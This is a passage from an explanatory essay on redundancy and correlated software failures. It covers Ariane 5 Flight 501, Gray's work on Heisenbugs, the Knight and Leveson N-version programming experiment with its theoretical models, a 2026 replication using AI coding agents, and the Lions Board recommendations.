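The alteration must preserve the meaning of the data. Sensors are never perfectly accurate, so a program can usually accept a reading changed by no more than the sensor's margin of error. If only the relative positions of some points matter, the program can measure them all from a new origin.

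An earlier version of the paper, in Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987), describes a trial on programs with known faults, which students had written for a previous experiment. Each program took as input a list of radar positions with coordinates between −40 and 40. Ammann and Knight moved each position to a random point on a circle around it, with a radius of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Programs that had failed on the original data were more likely to succeed on the altered data when the circle was larger.

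How well this worked varied greatly from fault to fault. Ammann and Knight plotted slices through two "failure regions", the sets of inputs for which a program gives a wrong answer. Neither region had gaps where the program answered correctly, but one slice had about 40 billion times the area of the other. A tiny shift in the input is usually enough to leave a very small region, but in a large one it leads to another input that fails.

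They also worked out how much retries should help. Suppose that when a program has failed on the original data, it fails on altered data with probability *q*. The probability that it fails at first and then on each of *n* retries is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = p\,q^{n}$$

where *p* is here the probability that the program fails on the original data. Because *q* depends on the fault and on the input, the calculation has to use the average of *q*ⁿ, which can be much larger than the average of *q* raised to the power *n*. To take an extreme case, suppose that altering the data always cures half of the failures and never cures the rest. The average of *q* is then one half, and three retries might seem to leave only an eighth of the failures. In fact they leave half, because the failures that survive the first retry will survive every other.

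Data diversity would very probably not have saved Flight 501. A unit that received velocities 1 per cent lower than the true ones would have overflowed only slightly later. Ashmore and colleagues make the same point about aircraft in general, noting that two working sensors measuring the same situation are unlikely to give very different readings, and that it is hard to add enough artificial noise to help without changing what the data mean.

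Separate sensors help when one of them breaks. If a damaged sensor produces an absurd value that the program cannot handle, only the unit connected to that sensor will fail, and an identical unit with a working sensor will continue. In this case, the second unit protects against the design error even though it contains the same error.

In the British failure, the code DVL could not be shifted by 1 per cent as a number can, but the secondary system did not have to receive the same flight plan. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the secondary system from receiving data that had already stopped the primary. It had designed the system never to lose a message, because a later message may amend an earlier one and be useless without it.

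### The same response

A fault that depends on timing or on the state of the computer's memory may not recur when a backup repeats the work. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Gray argued that most faults in well-tested software are of this kind. Gray worked for Tandem Computers, which made duplicated machines for customers who needed uninterrupted service. He studied seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 of the company's systems.

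Gray estimated that about 50,000 hardware faults had occurred in Tandem's systems and that fewer than 1 in 1,000 had caused a double failure or interrupted service, so the duplicate hardware worked very well against random failures. Gray also guessed that Tandem's 4 million lines of code still contained several thousand errors. Yet after excluding the early troubles of new products, Gray attributed only about a quarter of the system failures to software, an average of one every 50 years for each system. The backups ran the same faulty code, so something other than a difference in design must have protected the systems.

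Gray argued that testing and months of use remove the errors that cause a failure every time, because these are easy to find. Programmers call them Bohrbugs, after the predictable Bohr model of the atom. The remaining errors are mostly Heisenbugs, named after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle because they tend to vanish when examined. They cause a failure only when there is a rare coincidence, such as a brief device fault or two processes reaching the same data in an unlucky order. The coincidence has usually passed by the time a backup retries the operation.

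Gray tested this on the spooler, a program whose processes each had a partner. When one process detected a fault, it stopped and its partner retried the operation. The error logs of several dozen systems recorded 132 software faults, and the partner also failed in only one case. If this rate applied to the invented rocket above, the design error would still stop the active unit on 10,000 flights in a million, but the backup would also stop on only about 76 of them.

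This result came from one program on one company's machines, and Gray called the general claim a conjecture. The paper also reports a less favourable result from another operating system, MVS/XA, where special recovery routines kept the system running after 76 per cent of the software faults they handled. Those routines were not identical backups, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Together they suggest that a second attempt often succeeds, but 131 successes in 132 looks too high a success rate to assume elsewhere.

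A backup also has to run differently enough from the primary that the coincidence that caused the failure does not recur. Gray warned that if two copies execute the same instructions at the same moment, they "will fail in exactly the same way". Tandem's backups instead waited, and repeated the failed work after taking over. The standby inertial unit could not wait, because it had to track the rocket's movement from the launch pad onwards.

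Waiting would not have helped, because the overflow was a Bohrbug, a fault that recurs whenever the same conditions do. Engineers reproduced it on the ground by giving the software Flight 501's trajectory. The fault that a flight plan triggered in Britain's air traffic control system was another Bohrbug. NERL's engineers restarted the software and later the hardware, but the plan was still at the front of the queue, so the system received it and stopped again each time the connection returned. Automatic processing resumed only at 14:27, almost six hours after the failure, once Frequentis Comsoft's engineers had worked out that the plan had to be moved to another queue.

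The Boeing 787 fault is harder to classify. Gray lists counter overflow among the rare conditions that a restart usually clears, and a restart does clear this fault, which is why the FAA had operators switch off the power. But a backup helps only if its counter holds a different value. Four units that started together have the same count, so they all overflow at the same moment.

Gray saw little point in adding a third copy, even where copies worked well, because two were already so reliable that other problems, such as operator mistakes, caused far more failures.

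### The shutdown rule

The fourth premise held on Flight 501 because the inertial unit's specification required the processor to shut down after any exception. Lions concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", and that the overflow alone did not cause the mission to fail.

There are good reasons for a rule like this. Gray recommended that every module be "fail-fast", meaning that it either works correctly or stops, because a part that stops is easier to replace than one that keeps producing wrong results. The reasons were particularly strong on Ariane 5, which relied on a faulty unit to report its own failure.

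But the rule makes sense only if the other unit is likely to be working. With the invented figures above (random failures on 1 flight in 1,000 and a design error on 1 flight in 100), when the active unit fails, the backup has also failed 91 per cent of the time. Someone who assumed that every failure was random would put this at 0.1 per cent, and would see little risk in shutting a unit down at the first sign of trouble.

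The Lions Board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures. This culture rested on the view that software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault, and the Board had reason to believe that this view was also accepted in other parts of the Ariane 5 software. If software is presumed correct, an exception is a sign of broken hardware, and the sensible response is to switch to the other unit. The supplier implemented the rule because the specification it had received required it.

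On Flight 501 the rule switched off two healthy units. The Board was concerned that a software exception was allowed, "or even required", to halt a processor the mission depended on, because the same software ran in both units. It thought the units could have kept sending their best estimates instead.

How much harm a shutdown does depends on what happens next. NERL defended its system's rule of shutting down, arguing that the software could not determine whether one flight plan or many were at fault, and that stopping would immediately alert an engineer. Its controllers had up to four hours of stored flight data, and NERL could limit the number of aircraft taking off. The CAA review found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure. The rule caused enormous disruption but probably kept bad data away from controllers. Engineers have no time to find and fix a fault in a rocket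 that is already 30 seconds into its flight.

If the units restart quickly enough, a joint failure may do no harm. Ashmore and colleagues describe a test flight of a front-line military aircraft in which every computer failed and restarted as the aircraft passed the speed of sound. Its momentum and mechanical controls kept it flying, and the pilot did not notice. Engineers learned of the failure only because that test recorded an unusual amount of data.

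When an Airbus A330 landed in Taipei on 14 June 2020, its three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown, and it lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. This was the only report of the problem in more than 8.7 million flights using the software. Having three computers did not help, and the aircraft stopped in time because the manual brakes still worked without them.

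The Lions Board wanted engineers to stop presuming that software was correct and to treat it as faulty until the best available methods had demonstrated otherwise. It also wanted backup arrangements to take software failures into account. An engineer who presumed the software was faulty would have treated an exception in one inertial unit as a reason to doubt the other, because both ran the same program.

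## Whether separately written programs fail independently

In design diversity, engineers build redundant units to different designs so that they are less likely to share an error. The most thorough way to make a backup differ from the active unit is to have someone else write its program.

The best-known way to diversify software is N-version programming, which the computer scientists Chen and Avižienis proposed in the 1970s. Avižienis pointed out that a copied program keeps its dormant faults, so several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The programs run on the same input, and a voter takes the majority output. With three programs, the system gives the right answer as long as at least two of them do.

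Suppose that each of three programs fails on 1 input in 1,000, so that *p* = 0.001. If their failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx \frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The vote would then fail over 300 times less often than a single program. Some advocates expected voting to help so much that each program would need less testing. Someone even suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

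By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of different programs in real systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if their outputs differed. Two programs were enough because the aircraft could land without the system and the trains could stop, so nobody needed to know immediately which program was right.

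Teams that work from one specification will all reproduce any mistake in it. This matters for Flight 501 because the specification for its inertial units left out Ariane 5's trajectory. Advocates of writing programs separately hoped that the mistakes programmers make on their own would be independent.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification for part of a simple anti-missile system. Each program read up to 100 simulated radar points, checked 15 conditions, mostly geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

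The students received 15 worked examples and instructions not to discuss the project. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of 200 for every program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program. Any discrepancy or crash counted as a failure. They estimated that a million tests corresponded to about 20 years of operation, assuming something unusual appeared on the radar every ten minutes.

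The programs rarely failed individually. Six never failed, the worst failed on 9,656 tests, and the average failure rate was about 0.07 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, which rules out chance. On two of the tests, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

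Errors that fall on the same cases more often than independence would predict are called correlated errors. How strongly these were correlated is easier to see by comparing pairs of programs, which one can do from the published counts:

| Pair | Joint failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| If failures were independent | 0.4 |
| Two of the students' programs, on average | 13 |
| Two copies of one student's program, on average | 700 |

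Two separately written programs failed together over 30 times as often as independence predicts, but less than a fiftieth as often as two copies would have. Their beta factor, the share of failures they had in common, was about 2 per cent, within the range that engineers assume for hardware.

Pairs varied widely around that average. One program from Virginia failed on 323 of the million tests, and one from Irvine failed on all 323 of them, so using the Irvine program as a backup would have prevented none of the Virginia program's failures. Any of the six programs that never failed would have been a perfect backup, but nobody could have known beforehand which six those were.

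Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs and estimated that about half of them involved two or more programs. Some faults were slips, such as typing one letter in place of another, and these tended to appear in only one program. The shared faults were usually subtler. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and tested for only one.

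The students made these mistakes without copying anyone. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem they had found hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson suggested that people who solve the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. Another possible explanation is that ordinary testing removes random slips but leaves shared misconceptions.

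### The dispute over the result

The experiment angered some advocates of N-version programming. Nearly five years later, Knight and Leveson answered Avižienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avižienis argued that the experiment had tested only classroom programmers using a "casual programming process", and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in any of the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. In Kelly's experiment, for example, the average program failed on 27 per cent of tests, although Knight and Leveson conceded that those tests may have been chosen to be difficult.

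The critics also thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few. But the students had already tested their own programs, and a later study by Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made programs fail together. This is plausible because a tester who shares the programmer's misconception will not think to test for it.

Another objection was that a six-page specification left little room for programs to differ. Avižienis and Lyu had used 64 pages in their experiment. Knight and Leveson answered that a longer specification leaves less room, because the extra pages tell programmers which algorithms to use. They seem to be right, since Avižienis and his colleagues had themselves complained that part of their specification was too detailed.

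The critics' best evidence was that they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed from their six programs before acceptance. However, different faults can make programs fail on the same input, as happened with many of the students' programs. Counting identical faults therefore cannot show whether failures are independent, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose team included Kelly, did test for it and also rejected it.

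Joseph had a fairer point about voting. If two programs out of three fail but give different wrong answers, no wrong answer has a majority, so Joseph did not count this as a failure of the system. Knight and Leveson did, because the system still cannot give the right answer. Joseph's definition suits a system that can stop safely, such as a railway whose signals can turn red, better than it suits a rocket in flight.

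The reply is convincing on independence, which is all that Knight and Leveson claimed to have settled, but it cannot show that professionals would have produced the same result. They noted only that their most experienced real-time programmer had made several of the same mistakes as other participants, and that students' errors and designs might well be more random than professionals'.

### Why separate work does not make failures independent

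*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained mathematically why such a result was likely, a year before the experiment was published in full. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the programmers work in perfect isolation.

Competent teams could write many different programs from the same specification. For any input *x*, θ(*x*) is the proportion of all these possible programs that fail on it. θ(*x*) is near 0 for easy inputs and higher for hard ones. If two teams work separately, their programs fail independently on any given input, so the probability that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*).

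But engineers do not know which input will come next. To find how often both programs fail in use, they have to average θ² over all the inputs, weighted by how often each occurs:

$$P_{\text{both}} = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Here E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. The term (E[θ])² is what an engineer gets by multiplying the two failure rates. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. In any realistic problem, some inputs are harder than others, so separately written programs will on average fail together more often than the product of their failure rates.

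If one program fails on an input, that is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to have failed on it too. Similarly, two strangers who sit the same exam tend to get the same questions wrong because some questions are harder than others.

Suppose that half of all programs fail on 1 per cent of inputs and that no program fails on the rest. The average failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The probability that two programs fail together is:

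| Two programs | Calculation | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| If failures were independent | 0.005 × 0.005 | 0.000025 |
| Separately written | 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Identical copies | 0.01 × 0.5 | 0.005 |

In this example, with a beta factor of 50 per cent, separately written programs fail together half as often as identical copies do, but 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

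A majority vote helps only on inputs that most programs get right, so it does not help here. On a hard input, each of three programs is as likely to be wrong as right, so the majority is wrong half the time. The vote therefore fails on 0.005 of inputs, the same rate as a single program, and adding more programs would not change this. If 60 per cent of programs failed on the hard inputs, a vote of three would be wrong on 65 per cent of them, and a vote of more programs would be wrong more often.

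Eckhardt and Lee thought milder cases more realistic. In one such case, only 10 per cent of programs fail on the hardest inputs, and a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. A vote of five programs then fails about 100 times less often than one program, but an engineer who assumed independence would expect it to fail over 100,000 times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, rather than the five needed if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee made up the values of θ behind these figures, since nobody had measured any.

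Measuring the dependence is difficult for the systems that matter most. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculated that engineers need about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 46,000 for once in 10,000. At that rate, a limit of one failure in a billion demands would take 4.6 billion tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independence at such levels, and that the arguments for assuming it without experimental evidence were too weak.

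### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws on the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a manager makes the teams work differently, for example by giving them different programming languages or test methods. Inputs that are hard for teams using method A may then be easier for teams using method B. With a separate θ for each method, the probability that both programs fail becomes

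$$P_{\text{both}} = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if programs written with the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if one method's programs tend to fail where the other's are reliable. Unlike a variance, it can be negative and so reduce the probability of a joint failure. In the example above, suppose that programs written with method B also fail half the time on 1 per cent of inputs, but a different 1 per cent. Two programs, one from each method, would never fail together, whereas independent failures would sometimes coincide. If half of the hard inputs were the same for both methods, the joint failure rate would be 0.00125, half the rate for two programs written with one method.

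This is an argument for choosing methods with different weaknesses, but managers rarely know what those weaknesses are. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. They also warned that one method can be so much worse than the other that using the better one twice is safer. They showed that with majority voting, mixing methods can do harm even when all of them are equally reliable on average.

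### Programs written by AI

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI coding agents, which are systems that use a language model to write, run and correct code, to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models in all, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Newer models now outperform the ones they used, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

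Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

Most of these joint failures seem to come from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 contains them, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13, so a program with this fault would wrongly report that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

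Using different programming languages did little to prevent programs from failing together. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity explains some smaller groups of failures, but the specification was clear enough about the circle.

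Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took a majority vote in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

One program failed on 10,469 tests and accounts for over half of all the failures. Without it, the mean for a single program is about 173, much closer to 131. Outvoting a very bad program is still useful, since a developer may not know in advance which program is bad.

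Almost no group failed on close to the average of 131 tests. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, while the worst failed on 419 tests. The published totals fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs all fail on the same 419 tests. Any group with at least two of those programs would then fail on all 419, because the shared mistake wins the vote, and nearly every other group would have no failures. A developer who picked three programs at random would have a 31 per cent chance of getting a group that fails on all 419. The chance of picking a single program with at least one failure is 44 per cent, so voting helps, but much less than the fall from 387 to 131 suggests. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on less than one test in a million.

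One specification is a narrow basis for conclusions about AI programmers in general. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models and five languages. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and measured how much of the possible benefit voting delivered:

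$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{R_{\text{vote}} - R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{independent}} - R_{\text{single}}}$$

*R* is reliability, the proportion of cases in which the program or the vote is correct. An effectiveness of 1 would mean that voting worked as well as it would if the programs failed independently, and 0 would mean that it did not improve reliability.

The result was 0.43 for votes of three programs and 0.44 for votes of five. It fell below 0.3 when one model had written all the versions. A vote of five raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, but independent failures would have raised it to roughly 0.95. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or the wording of the prompt, which gives some reason to expect that panels of different AI models will also do better than copies. Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that nearly every program solved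 or nearly every program failed, so their figures apply to tasks of medium difficulty.

### Whether different designs are worth the cost

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of diversity but usually don't eliminate it. In every controlled experiment known to Littlewood and colleagues in 2001, systems with several versions were on average more reliable than single versions. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) calculated from Knight and Leveson's own data that a vote of three programs failed on average 19 times less often than one program, although some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

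Engineers could instead spend the money on making one program better. Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version design versus one good version* that three ordinary programs with a vote are more reliable than one excellent program, and cheaper in the long run where failures are expensive. Hatton expected the advantage to grow as programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the students' programs one at a time, starting with the worst, to imitate a better development process. The advantage of voting first fell from 19 times to 7, then rose to between 25 and 92 times when only the better programs were left. But in the NASA experiment with 20 programs, voting gave the smallest improvement under the conditions where the programs were most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell in advance whether better programs would increase or reduce the advantage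 of voting in a new project.

According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion to Hatton in 2001, arguing that spending a fixed budget on one good version usually gives more reliability than splitting it across several.

Besides writing the extra code, a project that uses different designs has to coordinate the teams, remove ambiguities from the specification that could make correct programs disagree, and build a voter. The voter has to allow for harmless differences, because two correct programs can round a number differently. Airbus nevertheless used different programs on its A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against this for the 777, according to Littlewood and colleagues, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch mistakes in the requirements.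 Boeing did use different types of processor.

A second design also brings its own errors. In the example with θ = 0.5, at least one program fails on 0.5 per cent of inputs if the two are identical copies, and on 0.75 per cent if they are written separately. The separate programs fail together less often, but the system has to deal with a failure more often. This is a good exchange if the system can switch to the working program or stop safely, but not if a single wrong program can do damage before anything detects it.

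The benefit of a different design also depends on how common design errors are compared with random failures. In the earlier example of two identical units, replacing one with a perfectly different backup could save almost 10,000 flights in a million if the design error occurs on 1 flight in 100, but only about 10 if it occurs on 1 in 100,000. An engineer with good evidence that design errors are rare may therefore reasonably prefer identical units.

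## What would have prevented the loss

The Board chaired by Lions ended its report with 14 recommendations, R1 to R14, most of which aim to find design errors or limit the harm they do. It did not ask for two inertial units of different design. Several of the recommendations would have saved Flight 501 with little effort, but they differ in how many other errors they would catch. In the table, "saved" means the rocket would have kept its guidance when BH, the alignment value, became too large for its format.

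| Remedy | Recommendation | Would it have saved Flight 501? | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch alignment off at lift-off | R1 | Yes | Errors in functions the flight does not need |
| Protect the conversion of BH | R5 | Yes, if the check did not itself stop the unit | Overflows in the variables engineers check |
| Keep sending best-effort data | R3, R6 | Yes, if the unit gave up only alignment | Exceptions outside the steering calculations |
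| Reject implausible data in the on-board computer | R5, in part | No | A single unit that sends absurd data |
| Test the real units on the real trajectory | R2, R10 | Almost certainly | Any error that the simulated flights trigger |
| Use a backup of different design | None directly, though R8 points that way | Uncertain | Errors that the two designs do not share |

### Switching alignment off

Recommendation R1 was to stop alignment immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight unless it is needed. Stopping alignment then would have kept BH small, because the rocket has almost no horizontal velocity on the pad.

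That wider rule would have been useful elsewhere. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* compared Flight 501 with four other losses and found that four of the five involved software that was unnecessary or was running when it did not need to. On Mars Polar Lander, for example, the touchdown software started early to avoid sudden changes in the processor's workload, and was probably already running when the landing legs unfolded. The software seems to have treated a brief false signal from the leg sensors as a landing. It shut the engines down 40 metres up, and the lander hit Mars at 22 metres per second.

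Leveson also asks whether Ariane 4 should have had the quick realignment function at all, a question the Board did not raise. The function was convenient, but the rocket could have flown without it, with an occasional delayed launch.

R1 does not address errors in functions that the flight needs. If the same overflow had occurred in the rocket's velocity calculation, nobody could have switched that calculation off.

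### Protecting the conversion

A check that replaced any BH value above 32,767 with 32,767 would have saved the flight. The value would have been wrong, but according to the Board, nothing in flight depended on it. A check that raised an exception would not have helped, because the exception would have triggered the shutdown rule. Leveson points out that simple range checks were easy to write in Ada without exceptions.

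This protects one variable. R5 is broader and calls for engineers to verify the range of every variable in the flight software and identify every assumption in the code about the data it receives. Leveson accepts that a spacecraft's computer cannot check everything, and says the mistake was in the analysis used to choose which variables to protect.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, also defended leaving out some checks, since engineers who have proved that something cannot happen need not test for it. They objected that the proof held only for Ariane 4 and that the code did not mention this limit. They called the failure a "reuse specification error".

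Their remedy was a contract, a statement in the code of what must be true before a routine runs and what the routine then guarantees. Eiffel, a programming language that Meyer designed, can check such statements automatically. For the routine that converted BH, Jézéquel and Meyer proposed this condition:

`horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`

"Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane" (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) concludes that an explicit condition in the code, stating the largest value the failed conversion could handle, would "probably" have prevented the crash. Tests might have violated the condition and revealed the problem. More importantly, reviewers would have seen the limit and checked whether Ariane 5 would stay within it.

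Garlington (1997), who had worked on flight control software for military aircraft, replied in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* that the proposed condition was "neither correct nor complete". The proposed routine starts with an integer, but the inertial unit failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the unit would have stopped before reaching the check. Jézéquel and Meyer had wrongly described the original number as a 64-bit integer, which probably explains the error. The condition also sets no lower limit, so a large negative number would pass the check and then overflow.

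A programmer could correct both mistakes in a minute. Garlington's other objections are harder to answer:

- The engineers believed that BH could not come near its limit, so they might not have thought the condition worth writing.
- Reviewers at the unit's supplier did not have Ariane 5's trajectory in their specification, so they would have had a limit but nothing to compare it with.
- The tests did not put the real software through that trajectory, so they would not have violated the condition.

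Leaving the checks on during the flight would not have helped either, because a violated condition raises an exception. Jézéquel and Meyer expected the limits on processor time to rule out in-flight checks anyway.

A contract would still have shown people reading the code the assumption about BH, which they otherwise could not see. It is therefore reasonable to say that a contract might have saved the flight, but "probably" is too strong. Dewar, an advocate of Ada, observed that almost any extra care at this point would have avoided the crash, so the crash is a poor argument for one language over another. In a reply published alongside Dewar's comments, Jézéquel accepted that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. It was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it somewhere new.

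### Keeping the units running

The inquiry board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending "best effort data" (R3), and suggested confining an exception to the task that raised it (R6). If the inertial units had worked this way, each would have stopped the alignment task when BH overflowed and gone on calculating angles and velocities from its working sensors. The flight would have survived even though nobody had foreseen the overflow. This is a large advantage over a range check, which protects only the variables that someone thought to check.

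Having a unit keep sending its best estimates after an exception works best when the rocket can do without the failed task. If the exception comes from the attitude calculation itself, the unit may only be able to repeat its last good value. If the rocket is turning at 1 degree per second, that value will be off by 10 degrees after 10 seconds. Garlington notes that the Board did not say how a unit should calculate its estimates.

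R3 also has a drawback, because Ariane 5 relied on a faulty unit to report its own failure. If a unit with a broken gyroscope kept sending data, it could steer the rocket off course while a working backup went unused. To avoid this, a unit that detected a fault could keep sending data but mark it as doubtful. The on-board computer would then use the other unit if that unit's data were unmarked, and otherwise use the doubtful data. The backup would still protect against random failures, and on Flight 501 the computer would have had two usable sources.

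None of this helps when software produces a wrong answer without raising an exception. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a file from its ground software gave thruster data in English units instead of metric ones. The software ran normally, and the spacecraft flew too low into the Martian atmosphere.

### Rejecting implausible data

The on-board computer swung the nozzles because it read a diagnostic message as flight data. It could have compared each new angle with the previous one and rejected any change too large for a rocket to make in a fraction of a second. Leveson says one of the basic rules of safe design is that error messages should be impossible to confuse with critical data.

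Such a check might have delayed the break-up, but it would not have saved the flight, because once the computer rejected the message, it would have had no other source of attitude data for the rest of the ascent.

Le Lann wanted the computer to vote among the inertial units. To outvote *f* units that send wrong values, a system needs more than 2*f* units, so it needs three to tolerate one faulty unit and five to tolerate two. But Le Lann concedes that more units would not have saved Flight 501, because all of them would have stopped.

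Le Lann also suggests that checks in the on-board computer would have made up for the missing check on BH. This is doubtful, even if Le Lann is right that the units sent BH to that computer, because each unit stopped during the conversion, before it had a converted value to send.

Plausibility checks are still worth having because they can catch a single damaged unit that sends nonsense without detecting a fault, a case that Ariane 5's designers neglected.

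### Testing the real units on the real trajectory

The inquiry board recommended running complete simulated flights with as much real equipment as possible (R2) and including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements (R10). Garlington thought an integrated test would have caught the fault even without reviews or any change to the code.

Leveson warns that after an accident it is always easy to name a test that would have found the error, but usually hard to show that anyone would have chosen that test beforehand. The warning applies less here, because the missing test was a simulation of the planned flight, and the project had at one stage intended to run it with real inertial units.

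Leveson also suggests that testers might have found the fault by feeding the unit values outside its specification, even if they had the wrong trajectory. They would certainly have seen it shut down, but the specification required a shutdown after an exception, so they might well have recorded a pass.

Realistic tests can reveal errors that nobody suspected, whether those errors began in the code, the specification or the division of work between companies. They are much less likely to reveal rare errors. If an error occurs on 1 flight in 100, for example, 100 randomly varied simulations have a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

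R10, which calls for including the trajectory in the specification, takes almost no effort and prevents no failure by itself. But anyone setting a range check, reviewing a contract or designing a realistic test needs the trajectory first. Leaving the trajectory out did more to disable the other safeguards than any other decision that led to the loss.

### What kind of error it was

Le Lann thought the Board was wrong to blame software errors. In his view, the real faults lay in system engineering, the work of turning a customer's needs into a complete specification for each part. If engineers had built the conversion into a chip, with the same 16-bit limit on the result, the flight would have failed in the same way, and the Board would presumably have called it a hardware design error. The size of BH depended on how the rocket flew, so a flight engineer should have supplied its range before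 any programmer started work.

*The Ariane 5 Failure*, Ladkin's overview, calls this argument compelling. The Board's evidence also supports it, because partners at several contractual levels, not just the programmers, had decided which variables to protect. But Le Lann overstates the difference by saying the Board's recommendations deal almost exclusively with software engineering. R2 concerns tests of the whole system, R10 the trajectory, and R14 the division of authority among the partners.

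Leveson looked for earlier causes and found complacency about software in all five accidents. In most of them, the components met their specifications but together caused the accident. Leveson also noted that the Ariane report contains almost nothing about how the programme was organised, apart from a hint in recommendation R14.

These writers use different labels, but each of their remedies would have led someone to compare the range of BH with Ariane 5's trajectory before the flight. They disagree about whose job that was and which method would have ensured it was done. Meyer and Le Lann each had a stake in the method they proposed. Meyer had designed Eiffel, and Le Lann's research group had developed a method of the kind he recommended.

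### Proof or a different backup

By Le Lann's argument, designers who assume that at most one backup unit will fail must first show that no fault can make all the units fail alike. Le Lann accepts identical units if designers prove that the requirements, the design and the sizes of its components are free of such faults. Otherwise, they must use units of different design.

A proof would have helped on Ariane 5 only if it had used the right trajectory. Le Lann's method requires someone to state such figures explicitly, but it cannot guarantee that they are correct. In its guidance on crewed spacecraft, NASA (2024) accepts that it is very difficult to prove that complex software has no hazardous behaviour, so it requires the system to be able to limit the harm. NASA leaves the choice between similar and dissimilar redundancy to the analysis of each design.

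A third option, beyond Le Lann's two, is to have identical units drop only the failed task, as R3 and R6 propose. The units can then all have the same error and keep running. This does not rule out common-mode failure, but it would have been enough on Flight 501.

NASA (2022) lists common defences against software failures that affect every copy, including dissimilar backup software, a reduced version of the main program, a restart, new software sent from the ground, and control by a crew. Ariane 5 had no crew, could not restart an inertial unit in flight, and broke up little more than two seconds after the active unit stopped. Only a different program or a reduced one would have been practical.

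Recommendation R8 is to reconsider which components are critical, taking into account software failures, particularly single points of failure. By that standard, the software in the inertial units was a single point of failure, even though two units ran it. R8 does not include a way to address this.

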